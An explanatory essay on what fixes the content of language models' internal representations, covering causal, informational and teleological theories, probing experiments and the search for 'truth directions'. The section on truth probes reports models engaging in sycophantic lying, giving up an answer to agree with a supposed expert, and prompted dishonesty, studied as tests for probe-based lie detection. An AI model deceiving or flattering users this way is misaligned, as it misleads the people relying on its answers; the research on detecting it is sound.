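# What fixes what an AI model's internal representations are about

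## The question and what an answer must explain

A theory of content explains what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. Philosophers developed such theories to explain how a thought can be about a cat, or about spring coming. Researchers now make similar claims about what patterns of activity inside AI models represent, such as Paris, a position on a chessboard, or deception. Whether those claims are true depends on what representing is and on what determines which thing a state represents.

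A language model receives the words "The capital of Poland is" and completes them with "Warsaw". Some state inside the model led to that word. What is that state about?

### From text to activation vectors

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and adds further numbers that mark its position. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) gives the step for one token at layer *l* as

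*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *m*(*l*)

where *h* is the token's list of numbers, *a* is what the attention part of the layer adds, and *m* is what the multilayer perceptron adds. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The perceptron works on one token at a time and combines what has arrived there. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), attention brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one token, and the perceptron turns the two into something specific to the Golden Gate Bridge. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

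An activation vector is the list of numbers a model computes for one token after one layer. Gemma-3-4B-it, the small open model that Zahedi, Zhu and Wu examined in *MicroLens* (2026), has 34 layers, so a five-token prompt produces 170 vectors of 2,560 numbers each.

These numbers come from training and are not chosen by hand. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token of some existing text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable in that context. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) puts the amount of text at hundreds of billions of words for models like GPT-3, and later models have had far more. In fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, people rate or compare the model's answers, or a program checks them, and further adjustments to the parameters favour preferred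 or correct answers. Unlike pre-training, fine-tuning can therefore score an answer by whether it is right and not just by how well it matches existing text.

An activation vector is also a point in a space, here one of 2,560 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space, and a single number gives how far a vector extends along it. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares directions to sliders. Each layer moves some of the sliders, and each slider's setting reflects how strongly some property is present. The idea that directions correspond to meanings is older than today's models. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the vector for "Italy" gives a result near "Rome".

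Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found something similar inside a language model. They asked GPT2-Medium for the capital of Poland after a worked example about France. At every layer, they applied the model's final output step to the unfinished vector to see which word would come out if processing stopped there. The vector decoded as "Poland" at layer 18 and as "Warsaw" after layer 19, because of what that layer's perceptron had added. When they inserted the same addition while the model was processing a nonsense string containing "China", "Beijing" became the top word. Over the whole set of capitals, the insertion made the right city the top word only 21.3% of the time.

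When Merullo and colleagues write that the vector "represents" Warsaw, they are making the precise, modest claim that "Warsaw" is the most probable word when the vector is decoded. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a wider engineering usage in which a representation is any internal encoding that a model can operate on. They accept this usage but object to moving from it to claims about what a model represents the world as being like, because it includes no account of what fixes content.

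### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" obscures this question because researchers use it in two senses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that it sometimes means a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes what that part is supposed to stand for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state, and the content is what that state is about, or how it represents things as being. For example, ink on a page is a vehicle, and its content might be that it rained in Kraków.

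Where a representation is in the network is a question about vehicles, and an experimenter can make a lot of progress on it without answering what the representation is about. Contents also differ in kind. A state might represent a city, a property like being a capital, or a whole claim, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and of these only the claim can be true or false.

Some things have content because people give it to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that the sign "%" means percent by convention, and a red octagon means stop for the same reason. Thoughts seem different, since nobody had to agree on what they would be about. The word "Warsaw" on the screen clearly gets its content by convention, because English speakers settled its meaning long before there were language models. But no convention determines what the state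 at layer 19 of GPT2-Medium is about. Either that state is about something in its own right, or the only content there belongs to the label that a researcher has attached to it.

Suppose it is about something. There are at least three candidates:

- a likely next word: the token "Warsaw" is probable here;
- what people write or believe: people say that Poland's capital is Warsaw;
- the city itself: Warsaw is the capital of Poland.

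In most text these go together, which is why they are so hard to separate. They come apart in odd cases. If a prompt opens a spy novel in which the Polish government has fled to Gdańsk, the likely next word may be "Gdańsk", though nobody believes that Gdańsk is the capital. If most websites had for some reason called Kraków the capital, a model that answered "Kraków" would be right about the next word and right about what people write, and wrong about Poland. (The candidates would also separate if Poland moved its capital.)

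Published papers differ on which candidate is right. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) takes the internal states of language models to encode the statistics of their training text, which favours the first candidate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from Gurnee and Tegmark that a Llama-2 model's states correspond to places and times. But it denies that this correspondence is enough to fix what the states are about, since two models can have similar internal geometry while responding to different properties of their inputs.

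### Four demands on a theory

A theory of content must choose between candidate contents, leave room for error, identify the vehicle, and explain behaviour.

Correlation is a poor way to determine which of several things a state represents. A state carries information about a condition when the two are statistically correlated, and almost any state correlates with many things at once. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cell's response correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects, and with a bit of texture. If representing something were only a matter of carrying information about it, the cell would represent all three. A theory may allow that in some cases the facts don't determine which one is represented, but it must then give a reason.

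Room for error matters because a state that cannot be wrong does not represent how things are. If smoke means fire in the way that tree rings mean years, then smoke cannot be false. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who sees a scrap of paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The person's state is directed at the paper but has the content *cat*, and this mismatch is misrepresentation. An apparent case occurred in the experiments of Merullo and colleagues, where the inserted addition occasionally produced "Vienna" as the capital of Armenia. Whether this was a mistake about Armenia or only a poor guess at a word depends on what the state was about.

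The vehicle is harder to identify than the phrase "the Tokyo direction" suggests. Zahedi and colleagues compared two ways of finding a direction for a word. The first takes the direction that the model's output step uses to score the word. The second works backwards from the output to find the change at a given layer that would, on average, most raise the word's score later on. For the same word, the two directions were almost perpendicular at layer 8, with a cosine of 0.06, and became similar only near the top of the network. They also had different effects. Adding the output direction at the last token made the model produce the word. Swapping one country's direction for another's at the country's own token, such as France's for Japan's, changed the answer to the new country's capital in 73% of pairs at layer 20 with the second kind of direction, but in only 2% with the output direction.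 Neither kind worked for antonyms, although copying the entire vector from another prompt worked 80% of the time. So one content may have two vehicles, the two directions may have different contents, or the vehicle may not be a single direction.

These results are some evidence against the next-word candidate, at least at the country's token, where the useful direction differs from the one that makes the model print the word. They do not show that the state is about France rather than what people write about it.

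Finally, content should help to explain what the system does. The arithmetic already explains, step by step, why "Warsaw" came out, so talk of content has to add something, presumably an account of why the system succeeds or fails when it does. An internal state that has no effect on what the system does can't contribute to that account. In questions about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Zahedi and colleagues could decode "Texas" at both the Dallas token and the last token, but the model used it only at the Dallas token. Replacing Texas with California there could redirect the answer, while the "Texas" decoded at the last token had no effect on it.

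### The frog, the fly and the pellet

The simplest theory of content is that a state represents whatever causes it. It fails, and the standard demonstration uses a frog.

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. Call the brain state that triggers the snap *R*. On a simple theory, *R* represents whatever causes it, so it represents flies because flies cause it. Suppose someone flicks a dark pellet past the frog, and the frog snaps at it. The theory can't count this as a mistake, even though it seems like one because there was no fly. Since the pellet also caused *R*, the content of *R* is *fly or pellet*, and the pellet fits that content. The same reasoning applies to anything else that triggers *R*, so on this theory *R* can never misrepresent what caused it.

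The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1984, called it the disjunction problem (a disjunction is an "or" statement). The difficulty also arises without error. Someone's question about a pet called Fido may cause a thought of a dog, but the thought is not about the question. Any fly also causes *R* through a chain of intermediate causes, including the light the fly reflects and the pattern on the frog's retina, and the simple theory gives no reason to say that *R* is about the fly rather than one of these.

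Even if *R* has a single content, that content could plausibly be *fly*, *frog food* or *small, dark, moving thing*. A frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong on the first two proposals but right on the third. Deciding what the state is about and deciding when it is in error are therefore the same task, and a theory cannot do it by counting causes. The main repairs base content on how the system uses the state, or on what evolution or training shaped it to do.

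The Warsaw state raises the same problem. The prompt about Poland's capital causes it. Suppose a misspelt version of that prompt, a question about where Chopin grew up, and a researcher who inserts the vector directly also cause it. On the simple theory, the state is about all of these. The Warsaw case is also harder than the frog's, because flies do cause the frog's state, while the city of Warsaw can affect a text-only model only through people who wrote about it.

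### Symbols, vectors and an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean something to the system itself, rather than being "just parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). This is the symbol grounding problem. Harnad illustrated it with a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of shapes the learner looks up is defined by more shapes, so no amount of looking up will connect the word for "horse" to horses.

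Harnad was thinking of programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and language models work differently. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the updated version of his problem the vector grounding problem. They note that a model's vectors are not arbitrary, since training places words with similar uses near one another. But this may not be enough to determine what the vectors refer to, because a person can know that two words have similar meanings without knowing what either word means. Similarities among vectors could determine reference only if their overall pattern matched the world closely enough to single out the right things, and theorists disagree about whether that is possible.

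Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the worry to language models. They claim that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning, which they understand as the relation between form and what speakers intend to communicate. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, each alone on an island, send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is so good at spotting patterns that it learns to predict how one of the islanders will reply. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. The octopus manages small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking, that she has some sticks, and asks what to do. Bender and Koller say that the octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, and so cannot help.

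The bear is the weakest part of the story, because current chat models do give usable advice about bears and sticks. The text they trained on is full of such advice, and a good enough octopus with enough traffic on the cable could do the same. But even an octopus that always sent the right reply might be tracking only which messages follow which. Its success would not show that any of its states was about bears, so good performance does not favor any of the candidates.

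This difficulty is specific to text-bound models, whose inputs, outputs and training data are all text. Many current models also take in images. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), Harnad argued in 2024 that adding images does not solve the problem. It merely replaces the Chinese-Chinese dictionary with a Chinese-image one, he argued, because the images also reach the system as statistical encodings. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that images are not sufficient for grounding, but they also consider them unnecessary, since they think some fine-tuned text models already have what grounding requires.

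### What content does not bring with it

The question here is separate from whether language models understand anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly set understanding aside, and most theories of content leave out consciousness. These theories are attempts to explain how a state can be about something at all, which requires much less than understanding or consciousness. On many of them, the state a self-driving car uses to register a stop sign has content, but few people would infer that the car understands traffic law, feels anything, or can be wronged.

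Answering the larger questions still requires answering the smaller one. On the usual philosophical definition, to lie is to state what one does not believe, so a lie detector that works from a model's internal states has to find something like beliefs in them. Williams and colleagues discuss experiments in which probes, small classifiers trained on activation vectors, could distinguish true input sentences from false ones. One team presented this as extracting the model's belief. But a state that tracks what is true and a state that tracks what most people would call true give the same readings on nearly all test sentences. They differ on matters where most people are mistaken, which is where a lie detector would be most useful.

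Similarly, suppose a direction becomes active whenever a model writes as though it were suffering. The direction might represent a kind of vocabulary, the feelings of a character in the text, or some condition of the model itself. The finding would bear directly on the model's welfare only if the direction represented the model's own condition, and even then someone would have to show that the condition matters morally.

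## Content as information the system uses

Informational theories are meant to repair the simple causal theory of the frog's state. On these theories, a state is about what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire.

The idea is attractive because anyone can measure whether two things are correlated, and correlation requires neither a convention nor a mind. Correlation also helps to explain success, since a frog that snaps whenever it is in a state correlated with flies will eat better than one that snaps at random. The same relation holds in artificial networks. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that if representing is a matter of carrying information, nothing special prevents a language model from representing the world.

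### Dretske and Fodor on error

The philosopher Fred Dretske developed the idea in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), and his definition is much stricter than correlation. A state carries the information that a fly is present only if, given the state and a normally working eye, the probability of a fly is 1. Dretske required certainty because a photocopy of a photocopy should still carry the information in the original letter. If each copying step were only 90% reliable, two steps would both succeed 81% of the time, and seven would all succeed less than half the time.

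The drawback is that information in this sense cannot be false. If a state ever occurs without a fly while the eye is working normally, it never carried the information that a fly was present. Dretske first tried to make room for error by separating a learning period from what comes after. While a child learns to recognise flies, an inner state comes to carry the information that a fly is present, and it keeps that content after the lessons end, even when a pellet triggers it. Fodor replied that a pellet would also have triggered the state during the lessons if one had appeared, so even then the state was correlated with flies or pellets. Dretske's proposal fits trained networks slightly better, because training has a definite last step. But a network makes errors throughout training, so its states rarely reach the certainty he required. He later appealed to what learning had recruited a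 state to do, which makes selection a further condition on content.

In *Psychosemantics* (1987) and *A Theory of Content* (1990), Fodor tried to explain content without appealing to history, by comparing the causal connections themselves. Pellets trigger the frog's state *R* only because flies do, so if flies stopped triggering it, pellets would stop too. But a frog that ignored pellets could still snap at flies. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, and he proposed that a state is about the cause on which its other causes depend in this one-sided way. On this account *R* is about flies, and the frog makes a mistake when a pellet triggers it.

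The theory still has to explain why the dependence runs in that direction. The easy answer assumes what the theory was supposed to explain, namely what the thought is about. It says that when a person takes a cow on a dark night for a horse, the cow triggers the thought *horse* because it looks like a horse, and that is the thought the person uses for horses. Without that assumption, the theory can appeal only to what the detector physically responds to, and in the frog this doesn't make the dependence run in one direction. *R* responds to small, dark, moving things, so a change that made it ignore flies would normally make it ignore pellets, and vice versa, unless the frog can tell them apart. Fodor accepted the consequence that frogs snap at small dark things and make no mistake about pellets. That may be tolerable for frogs, but it is a poor way of finding errors in general, because it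 doesn't count mistakes that a system's detectors could not have avoided.

Asymmetric dependence seems to support the view that a text-bound model's states are about words rather than things. Warsaw affects the state at layer 19 only through strings of text, and those strings would still have their effect if the city had vanished last year. A prompt about Poland's capital and a question about where Chopin grew up have little in common as strings, but both concern Warsaw, which could be a reason to think the state is about the city. However, both also make "Warsaw" a likely continuation, which matters for next-word prediction.

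### Measuring information in bits

Most researchers who study networks use a graded measure instead of Dretske's certainty. The mutual information between a state *S* and a condition *C* is

*I*(*S*; *C*) = *H*(*C*) − *H*(*C* | *S*)

where *H*(*C*) is the uncertainty about the condition before one looks at the state, and *H*(*C* | *S*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The unit is the bit. For a yes-or-no condition with probability *p*, the uncertainty is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which comes to 1 bit when *p* is one half and 0 when the answer is certain.

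Suppose the octopus on the undersea cable has intercepted a hundred telegrams, and someone on the island has recorded, for each one, whether a coconut was near the sender.

| | Coconut nearby | No coconut nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram contains "coconut" | 45 | 5 |
| Telegram does not contain "coconut" | 5 | 45 |

A state inside the octopus switches on exactly when a telegram contains the word "coconut". Observing the state reduces the uncertainty about whether the word is present from 1 bit to 0, so the state carries 1 bit about the word. It also carries information about coconuts. A coconut is nearby 90% of the time when the state is on and 10% of the time when it is off. In both cases, the uncertainty about whether a coconut is nearby falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so the state carries 0.531 bits about coconuts.

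The state is not necessarily about the word just because 1 is more than 0.531. If a state were always about whatever it carried the most information about, nothing could represent a distant thing. When one thing affects another only through an intermediary, the state at the end of the chain carries at least as much information about the intermediary as about the thing. Here the state carries as much information about the electrical pulses in the cable as about the word, and the frog's internal state carries at least as much about the pattern on its retina as about the fly.

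Now imagine a second octopus with a state that switches on exactly when a coconut is near the sender, however it manages this. In the ninety telegrams where word and coconut go together, the two octopuses' states are identical, and each carries a full bit about the word and a full bit about the coconut. Only the other ten telegrams can reveal a difference. An experimenter who tests on ordinary cases, in which people mention what is there, has left out the only ones that could decide the matter. (The figures also depend on how common each kind of telegram is, so they change when the world does.)

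Mutual information also cannot account for error, because a state that is reliably wrong carries as much information as one that is reliably right. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. The person reaches to the left for an object on the right, although their visual states carry as much information about its position as before. Those states are wrong because of how the person's reaching depends on them.

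### Harding's three tests

This suggests that content is the information a system uses. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this idea into a set of experiments. She considers the vectors a model computes at one place, such as a given layer and token position, across all the inputs of a task. These vectors represent a property of the inputs if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform the task, and a particular vector could misrepresent the property. She presents the three conditions as part of a theory of representation, not a complete one.

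To test whether the vectors carry information about a property, an experimenter trains a probe to predict the property from some of the vectors and checks it on others. The probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, is an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains about the property once the vectors are known. A successful probe therefore guarantees a minimum of mutual information, but a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because a better one might have succeeded. A powerful enough probe can also learn to work out the property for itself, because the vectors preserve almost everything about the input. Experimenters check for this by shuffling the labels and seeing whether the same kind of probe can memorise them.

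To test whether a model uses information about a property, an experimenter intervenes by altering a vector so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for every other property give about the same readings. Harding calls the second requirement the control condition. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, that is evidence that the model uses it. If the model switches to "was", the intervention has damaged something else.

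Testing for misrepresentation involves correcting information instead of deleting it. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model fine-tuned to judge grammar, wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the experimenter changes the word's vector until the probes classify it as a noun, again leaving their other outputs unchanged. If BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the original vector misrepresented the word.

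*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts close counterparts of the first two conditions but drops the third, on the ground that the possibility of misrepresentation adds nothing to a diagnosis of whether a system represents at all. That may be right, but the possibility of misrepresentation still matters when choosing between contents, because the frog's *fly* and *small, dark, moving thing* differ in which snaps count as errors.

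Whether a state is mistaken could also depend on the predictions it leads to. A commenter on the online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* proposes that a "horse" state triggered by a cow at night is mistaken if it leads to wrong predictions about what a flashlight will reveal. The proposal is attractive for animals, which go on to see and touch things, but a text-only model predicts only more text. Its "Warsaw" state would be mistaken when some other word came next, and the state's content would be about words.

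### Why deleting a property may delete its rival

Most practical methods fall short on the control condition. Iterative null space projection, a common way of deleting information, starts with a linear probe, which detects a property along some direction in the space of activation vectors. The experimenter removes each vector's component along that direction, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats the process until no linear probe can detect the property.

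Harding grants that the method gives coarse evidence about use, but she sees no reason to think it meets the control condition. For example, suppose a probe for the word "coconut" measures along the direction (1, 0), and a probe for an actual coconut measures along (0.8, 0.6). The vector (2, 1) scores 2 on the word probe and 2.2 on the coconut probe. Removing its component along the word direction leaves (0, 1), which lowers the word score to 0, as intended, but also lowers the coconut score to 0.6. If the model now does worse, the experimenter cannot tell which loss was responsible. Directions overlap whenever they are not perpendicular, and they cannot all be perpendicular when there are more properties than dimensions.

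The method also leaves some information behind. Its inventors found that a non-linear probe could still recover the property after they had removed every linear trace of it. If later layers read the property non-linearly, the model may still be using it.

Harding suggests a more careful intervention, which changes the vector in small steps and penalises any step that alters the other probes' readings. Another option is to experiment only on inputs where the two properties do not occur together. If nobody can change either property without changing the other, she thinks it may be indeterminate which one the model represents. That conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on the experimenter having thought of the other property and having examples to train a probe for it. Her examples are linguistic properties, such as part of speech, and she sets aside whether a model limited to text can represent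 things beyond language.

### The search for a truth state

Truth is a good test case because a representation that seems to track it could instead track probable wording or accepted opinion. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell looked for a representation of truth in two models of about seven billion parameters, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that they took vectors from five of the 32 layers and trained a small network to label statements as true or false. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it could not succeed by learning the facts of the topic. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that the network was right 71% of the time, compared with 53% when they asked the model itself after five worked examples.

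Burns and colleagues (2023) trained a probe without labels. They gave the model each question twice, once answered "yes" and once "no", and searched for a direction along which the two scores added up to 1 and one of them was close to 0. They reasoned that truth would fit this pattern because exactly one of the two answers is true. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was more accurate than the models' own answers by an average of four percentage points.

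In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found problems with both methods. Many properties besides truth, such as being the answer most people would give, belong to exactly one of a pair of opposite answers. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on statements containing "not".

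Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2024) replied by testing simpler statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and their negations. They found directions that separated true from false statements across topics and sentence forms, and shifting vectors along such a direction changed whether the model labelled a statement true. Probes they trained to distinguish probable from improbable text did badly at distinguishing true from false, which is good evidence against the view that truth probes only detect likely wording. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged, however, that simple and uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) traced the difficulty with negation to a pair of directions, one that follows truth in all statements and one that reverses when the statement is negative.

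More recent experiments have given less consistent results. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured each probe's AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the probe always ranks false statements above true ones. On affirmative statements about cities, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4. On the negated versions, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, and worked properly only in the middle layers.

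A state that registered only whether a city and a country belong together would produce exactly this result. "Paris" and "France" belong together, and "The city of Paris is in France" is true. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is also true, even though "Paris" and "Australia" do not belong together. Nobody could have distinguished this state from one about truth using affirmative statements alone.

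The middle-layer probes have limits too. A probe trained on whether two listed cities were both in a country scored 0.57 when the task was to count cities in a list of five, while a probe trained on the counting task reached 0.82. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth directions they found were almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, reworded or corrupted statements without changing which were true, and the probes got worse as the wording became less like ordinary text.

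*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one of them transferred well to the others. This is weaker evidence for a general truth state than it may seem, because one of the fictional truths was that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor, which happened only in Tolkien's novel. A probe that groups that statement with the boiling point of water fits "what the relevant texts affirm" at least as well as "how the world is".

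The same probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where the model gave up its original answer to agree with a supposed expert. They did no better on a dataset where the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as the lies in that dataset, because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked literal truth should therefore have scored near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations should have scored near 1.

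A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on every one of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction. But the pretence dataset reverses the labels, so a direction that works on all of them cannot be tracking literal truth. Something like "fits what the context calls for" would be a better description of what it tracks.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether a smaller Llama model uses the directions, by adding them to its internal states while it answered 1,024 factual questions. Most directions specific to one kind of statement slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, by an average of 0.05 in log-probability. The general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, and Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. Still, on this task the general direction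 passes Harding's test for information but fails her test for use.

Popular misconceptions are a natural test of whether a model's internal representations track truth or common belief. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* reports that Li and colleagues (2023) steered a model along directions associated with truthful answers, which raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong, from about a third to 65%. This is some evidence that the directions track truth rather than common belief. It is weakened by the fact that they found the directions using questions from the same set, where approved answers also share a careful, debunking style that the directions may be tracking instead.

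### Standards for belief

Even a reliable truth direction might not amount to belief. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposed four criteria for an internal state to count as belief-like:

- accuracy: its readings are mostly right on matters where the model could be expected to have the information;
- coherence: its readings fit together logically, so that a statement and its negation do not both score high;
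- uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects;
- use: it affects what the model does.

Current truth directions are quite accurate on simple facts. In the middle layers they also handle negation, which is part of coherence. Their uniformity is doubtful because they fail on counting and sycophancy, and the evidence on whether the model uses them is mixed.

The criteria are sensible requirements for belief, but they don't determine what the belief-like state is about. A state that tracked accepted opinion could meet all four, because accepted opinion is mostly accurate, is fairly coherent, covers every subject, and is very useful for predicting what people write.

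### Information at second hand

A language model's states may carry information about the world indirectly, through the text it is trained on. If the states correlate with the word "coconut", and the word correlates with coconuts, then the states carry some information about coconuts. Williams (2025) discusses this suggestion, which came from a reviewer, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* He does not try to settle whether it works, but he sees a significant hurdle. People often use words when the things they refer to are absent, as when they talk about the past, the future, fiction, or what might have been.

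Suppose the islanders mostly reminisce, so that a coconut is nearby for 30 of the 50 telegrams that mention one and for 20 of the 50 that do not. The octopus's state still carries 1 bit about whether the word appears, but its information about whether a coconut is nearby drops from 0.531 bits to 0.029.

A whole telegram carries more information than one word, and a state that responded to "I am eating a coconut" but not to "I dreamed of coconuts" would do much better than one that responded to the word alone. Language models are sensitive to such differences. More importantly, much of what people write does not depend on what is near them. The sentence "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" is no less reliable for being written in Lisbon. The mutual information between a model's state and this single fact is zero, because a condition that never varies has no uncertainty to reduce. But across two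 hundred countries, the city that a model's state corresponds to is strongly correlated with the actual capital. Williams's point is therefore much stronger against information about a speaker's surroundings than against information about lasting facts.

Models trained only on text carry information about the world, but they carry at least as much about the text, since they learn about the world only through it. Where most of the text is wrong, an internal state shaped by pre-training alone will match the text rather than the facts, though fine-tuning for correct answers could change that.

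## Content fixed by training history

A model might answer that the capital of Poland is Kraków because most of its training text called it that. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the model's internal state is supposed to match the text or the facts about Poland.

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain this "supposed to" by history. The idea comes from biology, where a heart is supposed to pump blood even if it is too diseased to do so. On the usual account, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of the same kind did that led natural selection to keep them. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but this is not one of their functions, because the noise never helped an animal survive. Unlike Dretske's early theory, teleosemantics allows for error, because a state can have the function of carrying the information that a fly is present and fail to carry it.

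Networks have no offspring, so natural selection does not give their states functions directly. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Papineau and Dretske hold that learning can also give states functions, and Justin Garson argues that a process can count as selection if it keeps some variants and drops others, even when nothing reproduces.

### What the frog's state is for

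A history of selection can be compatible with more than one function. Dretske illustrated this in 1986 with ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside the bacteria pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. In that case the magnets have failed if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacteria's history fits both descriptions, because the ones that found safe sediment found it by following the field. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content, which arises because a state that indicates something far along a causal chain does so by indicating something nearer.

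Ruth Millikan's solution is to look at the mechanism that uses a signal, which she calls its consumer. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when danger was near and wasted energy when it was not. So the slap means there is danger here and now, whatever the first beaver saw. In general, a signal's content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains why such consumers still exist. The condition need not have held every time, only often enough for the ancestors to benefit. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) gives a similar account of monkeys that run up trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call is true when the response it produces would help the monkeys survive.

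In the frog, the consumer of the state *R* is the machinery that shoots out the tongue, and its job is to feed the frog. It has done that job only when the tongue caught food, not merely when there was a small dark shape or a pattern on the retina. So on Millikan's theory *R* represents frog food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

Millikan's theory has trouble excluding from the content other conditions that the frog's success required, such as oxygen in the air, a fly free of infection, and no hungry crow nearby. Defenders exclude oxygen because it is there whether or not *R* occurs. Millikan excludes the crow because nothing that reaches the frog's eye when it sees a fly carries information about whether a crow is near. This reply is sensible, but it makes content depend on what the signal's producer can detect as well as on what its consumer needs.

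Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu raises a further problem for Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger and that they enjoy. These mutants climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it helps them escape. On Millikan's theory the state therefore represents the absence of snorf, though it seems much more like a representation of red. This is a good reason not to determine what a state represents from its benefits alone.

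Karen Neander argued instead that a state represents what it was selected to respond to, a view she set out most fully in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017). Things trigger *R* by being small, dark and moving, never by being nutritious, so *R* represents a small, dark, moving thing. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore seen it correctly, even though the pellet is not food. *R* can still misrepresent, for instance if brain damage makes it occur when nothing is moving. Neander argues that *R* represents the object rather than the pattern on the retina because the frog responds to the pattern as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

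In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea explains content by the outcomes a system achieves. The system must produce an outcome robustly, across varied inputs and conditions. Natural selection, learning with feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival must also have stabilised it. A state's content is then the condition whose correlation with the state most directly explains how the system achieves the outcome. If the outcome is getting food into the frog's stomach, the correlation between *R* and food explains it directly, while the correlation with small dark things explains it only because such things were usually food. This answer is close to Millikan's, but it depends on describing the outcome as feeding rather than as catching small dark things.

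None of these accounts quite supports *fly*, the answer most people would give first, because another insect of the same size would have looked the same to the frog and fed it equally well. The rival answers persist because small dark moving things in the ponds where frogs evolved were mostly flies, and flies were food, so the same snaps led to the same meals whichever way we describe the target. Neander's answer helps explain how the frog's vision works, and Millikan's helps explain why snapping keeps frogs alive.

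Coelho Mollo and Millière think that philosophers worry too much about such indeterminacy and should judge a theory of content by how well it explains what a system does. This seems right for frogs, but for language models the rival contents include the text, people's opinions and the world, and a theory needs to tell these apart.

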